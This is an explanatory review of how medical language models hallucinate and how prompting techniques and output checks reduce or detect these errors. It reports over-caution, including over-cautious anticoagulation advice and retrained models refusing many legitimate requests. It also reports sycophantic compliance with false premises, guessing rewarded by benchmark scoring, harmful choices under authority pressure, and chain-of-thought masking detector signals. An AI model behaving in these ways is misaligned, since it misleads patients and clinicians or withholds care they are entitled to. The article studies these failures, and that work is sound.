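# Catching and reducing hallucinated answers from medical language models: output checks, prompting techniques and the evidence for them

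## What is a hallucinated medical answer, and how is one counted?

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or not supported by the evidence it should rest on. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which clinicians, students and patients now consult on medical questions. An answer with an invented dose or guideline reads as smoothly as a correct one, so readers can't detect the error from the style. The two ways to reduce this danger without retraining the model are to change its input and to check its output. Published error rates for these methods range from a few percent to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers count.

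### How a model produces a false sentence

A language model continues the text it is given. This text, called the prompt, contains the user's question and any accompanying instructions or documents. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without looking up facts at any step.

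A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. If, after "the starting dose is", a model gives 60% to "5 mg", 30% to "10 mg" and 10% to "50 mg", then at temperature 1 the software draws with those probabilities, so about one run in ten prints the tenfold dose. At temperature 0.5 it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. If the most likely dose is wrong, a low temperature makes the model repeat the error. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) points out that providers do not promise identical output even at temperature 0. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced unique wording on up to 99% of runs at a low but non-zero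 temperature.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. These patterns cover spelling but not arbitrary facts such as a person's birthday. Errors on such facts have a mathematical lower bound. If 20% of the facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% wrong after this stage. Many medical facts appear in few texts, and *Can We Trust AI Doctors?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that medical datasets cover many diseases thinly.

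In the second stage, developers tune the model, often to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Tuning on human ratings also encourages false answers, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its survey of causes. False answers are still avoidable in principle, since a model that always printed "I don't know" would never give one, but such a model would not be useful.

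### Errors that call for different checks

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would exclude any answer that openly admits doubt. A broader medical definition, quoted in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, includes misleading information that could harm clinical decisions. For practical purposes, sorting errors by what it takes to catch them is more useful than settling on a definition.

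Some hallucinated statements contradict medical knowledge, and catching them requires a trusted reference. They are often close to correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of answers about European cardiology guidelines in which experts confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations. Of these, 42% were wrong numeric thresholds, 24% were errors in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% were invented attributions.

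A summary may contradict the patient's record or add something the record lacks, a distinction that *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) traces to early research on automatic summaries. "No known allergies" is unsupported if nobody asked about allergies, even if it is true. Counts of unsupported and false answers can therefore differ widely. Allaf and Ozcan examined 53 orthodontic answers that software had flagged for numbers without a source. They judged that 9 contained a wrong value, 36 were acceptable but unsourced, and 8 could not be settled.

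Invented references are the easiest kind of hallucination to test for, since a database either holds the record or does not. Allaf and Ozcan looked up all 143 DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) in the answers where no citation could be confirmed, and none existed. The same look-up works for invented medical codes.

A false detail can also come from the user. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 4,695 medical dialogues and case reports with planted traps, includes a question about what the "CRHI" of a patient's tumour would be and how it should guide treatment. No such index exists, so a good answer has to reject the question. A check of the answer alone can miss this kind of error because the false detail began in the prompt.

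An omission leaves no false sentence to find. Strictly, it falls outside the definition of a hallucination, but Zhu and colleagues count it as one, reasoning that it corresponds to a missed diagnosis. Accuracy figures can hide omissions. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* tested ChatGPT and Gemini on blood thinners and regional anaesthesia. ChatGPT matched the guideline in 64% of 50 answers and Gemini in 62%, but ChatGPT left things out significantly more often, while Gemini gave over-cautious advice in 22% of its answers and ChatGPT in none. Finding omissions requires a list of what the answer should have contained.

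### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Kalai's three birthdays differ, so anyone who asked three times would have grown suspicious. Other errors are the same every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's top answer, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same wrong meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied fell sharply as models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The study used trivia and science questions and models that are now well behind the best available, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in the models of late 2026.

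Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model, on 200 medical licensing-exam questions, each phrased five ways. The model gave the same wrong answer to all five phrasings for 77 of the questions.

Larger models can also change their answers when given the same hard case again. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, researchers submitted 107 cancer cases repeatedly and compared each later answer with the first. Treatment advice changed in 12.8% of comparisons for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. Yet Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent, was no more accurate than GPT-4o, the least consistent. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the hospital's specialist team in 67% of cases and GPT-4o in 73%. *The Consistency Dilemma in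 LLMs* (2026) similarly found that how consistent a given model was on a medical concept did not predict where it made mistakes.

A second model can help catch errors that the first model repeats, because models often fail on different questions. Llama 3.1 70B made the same repeated error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues instead classify errors by whether any rephrasing of the question produces the right answer. If one does, the error is a "semantic illusion"; if none does and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation". In tests of two mid-sized models on general-knowledge questions, seven methods that rely on measures of uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Other work uses "confabulation" to mean a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily between runs,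 as *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* explains. The invented birthdays fit that older sense, and they could also fit the newer one if no rephrasing ever produced the right date.

### What a percentage is a percentage of

A response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error, while a statement-level rate is the share of individual statements that are wrong. The response-level rate is nearly always much higher. If an answer has 20 statements, each 98% likely to be right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one such answer in three contains an error. The chance of an error-free answer is 90% with five statements and 36% with fifty. For 95% of 20-statement answers to be error-free, each statement would have to be about 99.75% reliable.

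Real errors are not independent but cluster within answers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested document-based questions outside medicine and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers, with an average of four in each of Gemini's faulty answers. For a given number of errors, clustering reduces the share of answers that contain one. The 20-statement answers above contain 0.4 errors on average, so if errors always came in fours, only one answer in ten would have any. In practice, the share of answers with an error is still much higher than the share of claims that are wrong. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), one system built on a small Llama model got 9.5% of its claims wrong on questions about European data protection law, and 48.3% of its answers contained an error.

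Some studies use units other than the response or the statement. Lu and colleagues scored each answer by the share of its grading criteria that it failed, and reported rates from 29.1% (Claude-4-Sonnet) to 59.0%. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models assign codes from SNOMED, a standard medical vocabulary. In one setting, 19% of the codes Claude Sonnet wrote did not exist. Counting each distinct code once raised the figure to 53%, probably because most invented codes appeared only once while real codes recurred.

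### How to score a check

Suppose a hospital runs a check on 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The check flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it flags, is 10%. If the hospital withholds every flagged answer, 830 remain, of which 20 are wrong. Coverage, the share of questions still answered, is then 83%, and the error rate drops from 10% to 2.4%.

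Fewer than half of the 170 flags point to a real error, and that proportion falls as models improve. With 20 wrong answers in the 1,000, the same check would raise 114 flags, of which 16 would be real errors. Similarly, only 284 of the 606 instances flagged in the cardiology audit were true hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by the checker, and the rest came from differences between sources or guideline versions.

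Many checks give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the cutoff. AUROC measures how well such a score separates wrong answers from right ones across all possible cutoffs. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a more suspect score than a random right one. Suppose higher scores are more suspect, three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

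Tan and colleagues used this measure to test semantic entropy, a score that rises as repeated answers to the same question vary more in meaning. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between repeats. For errors that stayed the same, it was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse, because a wrong answer repeated every time gets a lower entropy score than a right answer that varies somewhat. The overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test.

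Calibration is a separate property: how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. If 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but its percentages would be misleading if taken literally.

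### Does the hallucination rate track clinical risk?

The usual hallucination rate counts a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol as one hallucination each. Allaf and Ozcan asked whether that rate is a useful measure of danger to patients. In May and June 2026 they asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, once each, with no search tools. Forty-five of the questions named something that does not exist, such as an invented bracket system or skull measurement. Any confident elaboration on these was wrong by design, so no expert opinion was needed to identify it as a hallucination.

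They then sorted errors by what could happen if a clinician acted on them. Invented protocols, outdated clinical claims and wrong numbers counted as clinically consequential. They put invented devices in a middle tier, reasoning that these waste time and money, and bad citations or attributions in the lowest. Of 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained some hallucination and 65 (13.0%) contained a clinically consequential one.

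| Model | Any hallucination | Any, leaving out citations whose look-up failed | Clinically consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

The middle column corrects for 78 answers whose only fault was a citation that the software never managed to check. The differences in the first column also come from citations. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, and searches found no record of 49% of them, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per answer, and searches found no record of 16%.

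The two measures rank the models in almost the same order, although Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the rankings differ. Only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places between the first and last columns. The gap between the models shrinks from 27 points to 6, and no pair of models differed reliably on the clinical measure. But with 100 questions, the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a real 6-point difference, and Llama 3.3 still produced 60% more consequential answers than Claude Opus 4.5.

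Consequential errors appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and in 1.8% of the others. Part of this difference comes from the coding rules, which allowed an error to be coded as an "invented protocol" only if the question had an invented element. The researchers also devised their own severity tiers, and no outside clinician rated the answers. Under six alternative definitions of "clinically consequential", the overall error rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the rate of clinically consequential errors, so the existence of a gap between the two rates is much more certain than its size.

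These rates come from a stress test, and results on ordinary questions are very different. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.6% of 233 exam questions correctly. The same model hallucinated in 73% of its orthodontic answers, which were long free text checked for any fault, whereas the genetics exam was scored on the option chosen.

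### How people grade the answers

Most medical studies rely on human judgement at some point, but in different ways. In some, people rate each answer. Lu and colleagues had 60 licensed physicians validate the grading criteria, then scored the answers with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Allaf and Ozcan used software for most of the coding and resolved the doubtful numbers themselves.

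*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* reviewed 71 health care studies from 2023 to mid-2025. In 51 studies the graders were clinicians from a single specialty, and 22 studies used only one or two graders. Factual correctness was a criterion in 45 studies, potential harm in 12, and stability across repeated answers in 8. Rating scales ranged from 3 to 12 points. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in another, and five studies did not define their criteria. *Understanding Large Language Models in Healthcare* describes similar gaps in an earlier review of 142 publications.

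Experts also disagree. Allaf and Ozcan cite a comparison in which the three orthodontists who served as the reference standard reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. A panel like that cannot distinguish two models whose scores differ by a few points. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results because their definitions, models and outcomes differed too much. The most informative comparisons are therefore those within one study, where the same graders score the same questions with and without a technique.

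### The techniques

Techniques that shape the answer:

- Warning prompts tell the model that its input may contain false details and that it should say when it is unsure.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and places the passages found in the prompt.
- Citation instructions ask the model to name a source for what it states.

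Techniques that check the answer:

- Consistency sampling asks the same question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of error.
- Confidence scores estimate how likely an answer is to be right, from token probabilities or from the model's own stated figure.
- Self-verification has the model review and revise its own answer.
- Claim-by-claim checking splits an answer into single statements and compares each with a patient record or trusted source.

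## Which instructions in the prompt reduce false medical claims?

The easiest way to change a model's answers is to change the text around the question. A developer can do this once, in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's messages), and the change applies to every conversation. Two kinds of instruction stand out in the medical evidence, warnings and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. A one-line warning cut one kind of error by almost 90% in GPT-5, but only on cases where researchers had planted a false detail. Chain-of-thought prompting helps on exam-style questions but can make answers about patient records worse.

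### Warnings about false details

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested a prompt warning meant to reduce errors that originate in the user's input. They wrote 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians validated, and put one invented detail into each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a disease. They counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by interpreting the result of the non-existent test. They ran each case once through six models under each of three conditions (default settings, a warning added to the prompt, and temperature 0), which gave 5,400 outputs.

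The warning was a single line. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an announcement from the team's own hospital system, Mount Sinai, describes it as a reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. Such a line contains no medical facts and does not identify the suspect detail.

Averaged over the six models, the warning lowered the hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%. With 300 outputs per condition, random variation could plausibly shift that 30-point drop by about 7 points either way, which is too little to put the effect in doubt. Medical Economics (2025) reports rates of up to 83% without safeguards. One of the senior researchers told Mount Sinai that the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the average cut was one third and GPT-4o's was more than half.

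Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly improve results. This is unsurprising, because when a prompt presents an invented sign as a finding, the most likely continuation treats it as real. Each case came in a short and a long version with the same medical content, and the short versions had slightly higher odds of a hallucination.

Much of the same team then repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5, in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). They inserted one fabricated detail into otherwise standard cases, and GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs. With a single warning prompt, the rate was 7.67%, which would match 23 failures in 300 runs.

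| Model | Without the warning | With the warning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, average | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning in the prompt and much better with one. The warning added no medical knowledge, so in more than half of the cases GPT-5 could already have avoided the error but didn't. A newer model seems to follow the instruction better, but its tendency to go along with the user by default has not improved. Choosing between the two models by their default behaviour would therefore have led to the wrong choice for a product with a built-in warning.

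### What a seeded test leaves out

The GPT-5 result has two possible explanations. The model may already detect unfamiliar terms but flag them only when prompted, or the warning may make it question everything, including real findings. These experiments can't distinguish between the two because every case contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned every detail would have scored a perfect 0%.

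The experiments measured sensitivity but not the false-alarm rate, which matters because most real prompts contain no invented disease. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 contains a false detail. Over 10,000 prompts, a warning that works as well as it did on GPT-5 would prevent about 57 bad answers. If it also led the model to challenge a genuine detail in 1% of the other 9,900 prompts, it would cause 99 needless challenges. The warning could still be worth using, since a needless question usually does less harm than advice about a disease that does not exist. But the 1% is made up, and the real rate could be a tenth of that or twenty times as much. Researchers could measure it by running each case twice, once with the invented detail and once with a real one in its place.

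The scoring also counted an answer as a success if it rejected the invented sign but recommended the wrong dose of a real drug. The results therefore show how well models handle false premises, but they are little evidence about ordinary questions, where the error comes from the model's own recall. A warning that the input may be wrong does not address that kind of error.

Some instructions target the model's own recall. In one set of tests on Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical hallucination tasks, researchers added system prompts that told models to act as knowledgeable medical experts, avoid assumptions and not fabricate. These prompts noticeably improved results, particularly for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. The researchers were cautious about the result because other work has questioned whether expert personas reliably help on factual tasks.

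False premises can also be harder to spot than an invented word. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that gave nine models more than a million prompts. Some contained real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, others contained health myths from Reddit, and the rest used 300 short scenarios written by physicians. One altered discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

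That recommendation contains only familiar words, so a model has to detect that the advice itself is wrong, without a strange term to flag it. The researchers did not test a warning prompt on these notes, and there is no good reason to assume the 88% reduction would carry over. A general warning should help most when the text already contains a sign of error, such as an unfamiliar term.

### A reminder to check unsafe orders

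*LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* reports a related experiment that gives some idea of how robust short reminders are. The experiment gave 20 models clinical cases with a safety or ethical dilemma. Each case was presented neutrally and under six kinds of social pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, such as an order from an authority or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Some runs added a brief cue to "verify or escalate if unsafe". Across about 10 million outputs, the rate of harmful choices was 16.6% without the cue and 10.1% with it.

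Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, also reports that 19 of the 20 models improved. All were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can obtain. The large number of outputs came from only 601 cases, including 501 synthetic variants of 50 templates and 100 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The models chose from prepared options, so the study tested whether they followed instructions more than whether they hallucinated.

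Still, the reminder reduced harmful choices more than removing social pressure did. Without the reminder, the models made harmful choices in 14.3% to 16.0% of runs with neutral wording, not far below the 16.6% average across all wordings, so most of the harmful choices did not depend on social pressure.

The answers also varied between runs. Nordqvist reports that in 80.4% of matched groups of ten runs, every answer fell in the same response category. In the remaining fifth or so, the category changed between runs, sometimes from safe to harmful choices or the reverse. A single safe answer after adding a reminder is therefore very little evidence that the reminder works.

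### Permission to say no

Models also go along with premises that contradict facts they can recall correctly when tested. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this using drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other makes no sense. In an example from Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, the user claims that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. All five models in the study scored near-perfectly on matching brand names to generic names, so they had the information needed to refuse.

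The researchers sent each model 50 such requests under four versions of the prompt: the request alone, the request with permission to reject it, the request with a cue to recall how the drugs are related, and the request with both additions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies into four types, and people validated its grading.

| Model | Rejected, bare request | Rejected, with permission | Rejected, with permission and recall cue |
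|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 64% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | better than 0%, figure not given | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | about the same as bare | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | about the same as bare | 66% without a correct reason |

With the bare request, the three GPT models wrote the false information every time. When the prompt said that refusal was allowed, GPT-4o rejected 31 of 50 requests, up from 0. Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to training that rewards helpfulness. The result fits that explanation, since the instruction changes what counts as a helpful reply without changing the model's knowledge. The Llama models did not respond to permission alone and also needed the recall cue.

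The recall cue has a serious practical flaw, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever writes it has to know in advance which fact would show that the request is illogical. That is easy for a researcher who has built all 50 requests around paired drug names, but a hospital offering a chatbot to patients can't anticipate the relevant fact for each question. Permission to refuse doesn't require this knowledge, so it is the part of the remedy that a developer could realistically copy.

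### What caution costs

An instruction that makes a model more cautious could also make it less useful, through refusals, vague answers or omitted detail. There is little evidence on this. The clearest measured drawback in these experiments is in the last row of the table, where direct refusals by Llama 3 8B that gave no correct reason rose from 2% to 66% with both hints. The model should have refused these requests, so this counts as an improvement in safety. But a patient who reads only that the model can't help won't learn that the two names refer to one drug, and may take both.

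Chen and colleagues checked whether models also refused sensible requests, but only in two models that they had retrained to reject illogical ones. After retraining, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 logical requests and Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20. They concluded that retraining had not led to over-rejection, partly because the models always explained their refusals. Still, refusing 25% and 40% of legitimate requests is a lot, although 20 requests give only a rough estimate. Prompting may well cause fewer of these refusals than retraining, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the same check on the prompted models.

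Over-caution is a medical error when it keeps a patient from treatment. A warning prompt could lower the hallucination rate while making over-cautious answers, like Gemini's on blood thinners, more common. A study that counted only hallucinations would report this as a success.

### Asking for the reasoning first

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason in steps before it answers, rather than trying to change its attitude to the user. In the simplest form, the developer adds "Let's think step by step" to the end of the question. More elaborate versions list the steps, for example by asking the model to state the relevant findings, consider what could explain them, and then give a diagnosis.

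Telling the model to reason before it answers can help because it predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own. For example, a child who weighs 12 kg may be due 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, from a syrup with 120 mg in every 5 ml. If the user asks only for the volume, the model has to produce "7.5 ml" straight away. If it reasons first, it can work out the dose (12 × 15 = 180 mg), then the syrup's concentration (120 ÷ 5 = 24 mg per ml), then the volume (180 ÷ 24 = 7.5 ml). Each step is easier than the whole problem, and the model can use each written result in the next step. Writing out the steps may also help the model detect a conflict between a provisional answer and the details of the case.

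The order in which a prompt asks for evidence and a conclusion also matters. *Med-HEAL* (2026), which compares several ways of prompting medical models, distinguishes evidence-first from conclusion-first prompts. If the model states its conclusion first, the reasoning it writes afterwards can't have shaped that conclusion and only justifies it.

The strongest medical evidence for chain-of-thought prompting comes from tests of 11 models, seven general-purpose and four specialised for medicine, on seven tasks that covered medical reasoning and information retrieval. The prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons, after correcting for multiple comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

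The 86.4% is the share of comparisons in which the instruction made a reliable difference, and it doesn't measure how large that difference was. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the best performers, so its gain of about ten points may not be typical. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. A hospital that chose a medical model and relied on prompting to reduce its hallucinations would probably have done better with a general-purpose model.

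Physicians who audited the remaining errors traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning, such as mistaking the order of events or the direction of cause and effect. These errors do not seem to come from a lack of facts, the cause that most of the rest of this literature assumes, so adding facts to the prompt would not obviously fix them. The audit also complicates the case for chain-of-thought prompting, which was supposed to improve reasoning.

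Reasoning helps little with some tasks that depend on memorised facts. The Med-HALT benchmark includes tasks in which a model must spot a nonsensical question or recognise that none of the offered answers is correct, and careful reasoning can help with both. In another task, the model must give the title of a paper from its PubMed number alone. The title can't be worked out from the number, so a model either has it memorised or invents one. Step-by-step reasoning should likewise help little with a dose threshold or citation that the model has only partly memorised.

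### Where written reasoning hurts

Chain-of-thought prompting may make models less reliable on clinical text, although it makes their answers easier to interpret. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, after testing 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages and finding systematic patterns of failure. Unlike exam questions, the notes in electronic health records are long, fragmented and noisy, and the task is typically to find information in them rather than to reason out an answer.

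That difference probably explains much of the conflict with the favourable results. Suppose a record mentions warfarin in three places: prescribed in March, stopped in June, and still on an old medication list in September. To say whether the patient still takes it, the model must find the right entry and read it correctly. A long chain of reasoning adds little to this and gives the model more chances to misquote a date or wrongly conclude that the old list is current. The dose calculation, by contrast, depended on working through intermediate steps. Chain-of-thought prompting may therefore raise a model's exam score without helping it summarise or search charts.

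Working in steps also carries early mistakes through to the answer. If the model in the paracetamol example misreads 12 kg as 21 kg, it can do the rest of the arithmetic correctly and still give 13.1 ml, almost double the right volume. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found this pattern in a stress test that used seven specialised AI checkers, one for each category of medical error. Chain-of-thought structuring made answers better organised, but it carried early false premises forward and raised the rate of logic errors to 26%.

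If the prompt contains a false finding, as in the warning experiments, and the model starts its reasoning by listing the findings, the false finding becomes part of the basis for its argument. Asking for reasoning and warning about the input are therefore not interchangeable. There is a case for putting the warning first, so that the model questions the premises before it reasons from them, but none of these experiments tested that combination on cases with planted false details.

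Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested several versions of chain-of-thought prompting outside medicine and ran common hallucination detectors on the answers. The models hallucinated less often, but the detectors became worse at telling the remaining hallucinations from correct answers, because the prompting obscured the signals they relied on.

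A likely reason is that once a model has written an argument for an answer, that answer is the natural next thing to write, whether or not the argument is sound. Suppose that, without reasoning, a model assigns its wrong answers a probability of about 60% and its right ones about 90%. A detector with a cutoff at 75% separates them. If the model reasons first, both probabilities may rise above 95%, and the detector then catches none of the wrong answers. Human readers face a similar problem, since a wrong answer is more persuasive when it follows a tidy argument.

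Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the prompt reduces errors and how much it weakens the detector. Suppose again that a detector catches 80 of 100 wrong answers, so 20 get through. If chain-of-thought prompting halves the errors to 50 but the detector now catches only half of them, 25 get through, so the system as a whole is slightly worse even though the model has improved. Without a detector, the same prompt would have halved the errors that reach the reader. A team that combines the two needs to measure the detector on answers produced with the prompt it will use.

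### Models that already reason

Much of this evidence comes from models that answered immediately unless asked to reason. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, often in text the user never sees, so telling these models to think step by step partly duplicates what they already do.

A chain-of-thought instruction may still help models that already reason before answering. In the Med-HALT tests that included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the recent models started from a high level and made moderate but consistent gains with a simple chain-of-thought prompt. Some older models, including medical ones, started low and had more room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, made a large gain. The instruction may make models reason for longer or more explicitly on questions they would otherwise treat as easy, though the tests did not examine this. All of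 these models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the benefit should shrink as built-in reasoning improves.

Models with built-in reasoning still benefit from warnings. GPT-5 can reason before it answers, but without a warning it elaborated on invented details in 65% of runs. Adding a one-line instruction to be careful lowered that rate. On this evidence, a model can reason well from a premise without questioning whether the premise is true. Cheng and colleagues also tested reasoning models and found the same loss of detection signal.

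Apart from any effect on accuracy, the visible steps make errors easier to catch. A bare "13.1 ml" doesn't show how it was calculated, but a clinician who sees "weight: 21 kg" in the working can spot a wrong weight in seconds. This only works if someone reads the steps and has the chart at hand.

### Telling the model about the patient

Developers can also add facts about the case to the prompt. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave seven image-reading models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images, each with two different prompts. The first prompt asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The second also gave the type of scan and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Two radiologists judged whether each answer reported a finding that was not in the image, or misidentified the type of scan or the body part.

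With the clinical context, the hallucination rate fell from 83.5% to 67.4%, and diagnostic accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%. The starting figure is slightly uncertain, because the count printed next to it, 1,026 of 1,260 answers, works out at 81.4%. The prompt with context also asked which imaging finding had led to the diagnosis, so part of the effect could come from that question. It also named the type of scan, so the models no longer had to identify it. Errors about the scan type or body part fell from 6.8% to 2.5% of answers. But fabricated findings, which made up most of the hallucinations, also became less common.

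The models may not have been interpreting the images any better. When given clinical details, all of them often relied more on the text than the image to explain their diagnoses, and many explanations explicitly cited the symptoms or the patient's age. Someone who knows that an elderly patient has a swollen abdomen and no bowel movements can guess at a blocked bowel without looking at the scan. The added details also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

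The researchers ran the models between December 2024 and March 2025. Even the best, Gemini 2.0, hallucinated in 51.7% of its answers. Newer models do not always do better on images. In a separate comparison reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*, GPT-5 described at least one non-existent finding in 60% of exams, compared with 46.8% for the older GPT-4V.

Clinical context in a prompt helps only to the extent that it is accurate. GPT-4o was among the models that gained accuracy from a few lines of clinical text, but it also elaborated on an invented detail in 53% of the seeded cases. The same reliance on the text could explain both results. A longer patient history gives the model more useful information but also more errors it could repeat, so a warning about possible errors in the input becomes more useful as the history gets longer.

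## Does giving the model retrieved documents make its answers more accurate?

Developers can add medical knowledge to the prompt as well as facts about the patient. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of guidelines or textbooks for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. Developers can update the collection without retraining the model. Results vary widely. Access to one cancer guideline cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 42% to 4% across five models, while searching a much larger collection lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on published cases by 5 percentage points. Much of the variation depends on whether the search finds information the model lacked.

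### From a document to an answer

The developer first splits the documents into chunks short enough for several to fit in a prompt. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) split the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity into chunks of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring chunks shared 64 tokens, so that a sentence on a boundary would usually stay whole in one of them. A bad split causes errors that later steps can rarely repair. If "do not give to patients with kidney failure" lands in a different chunk from the dose it qualifies, the dose looks safe for everyone. Tables are especially easy to damage, since a row of doses means little without its column headings.

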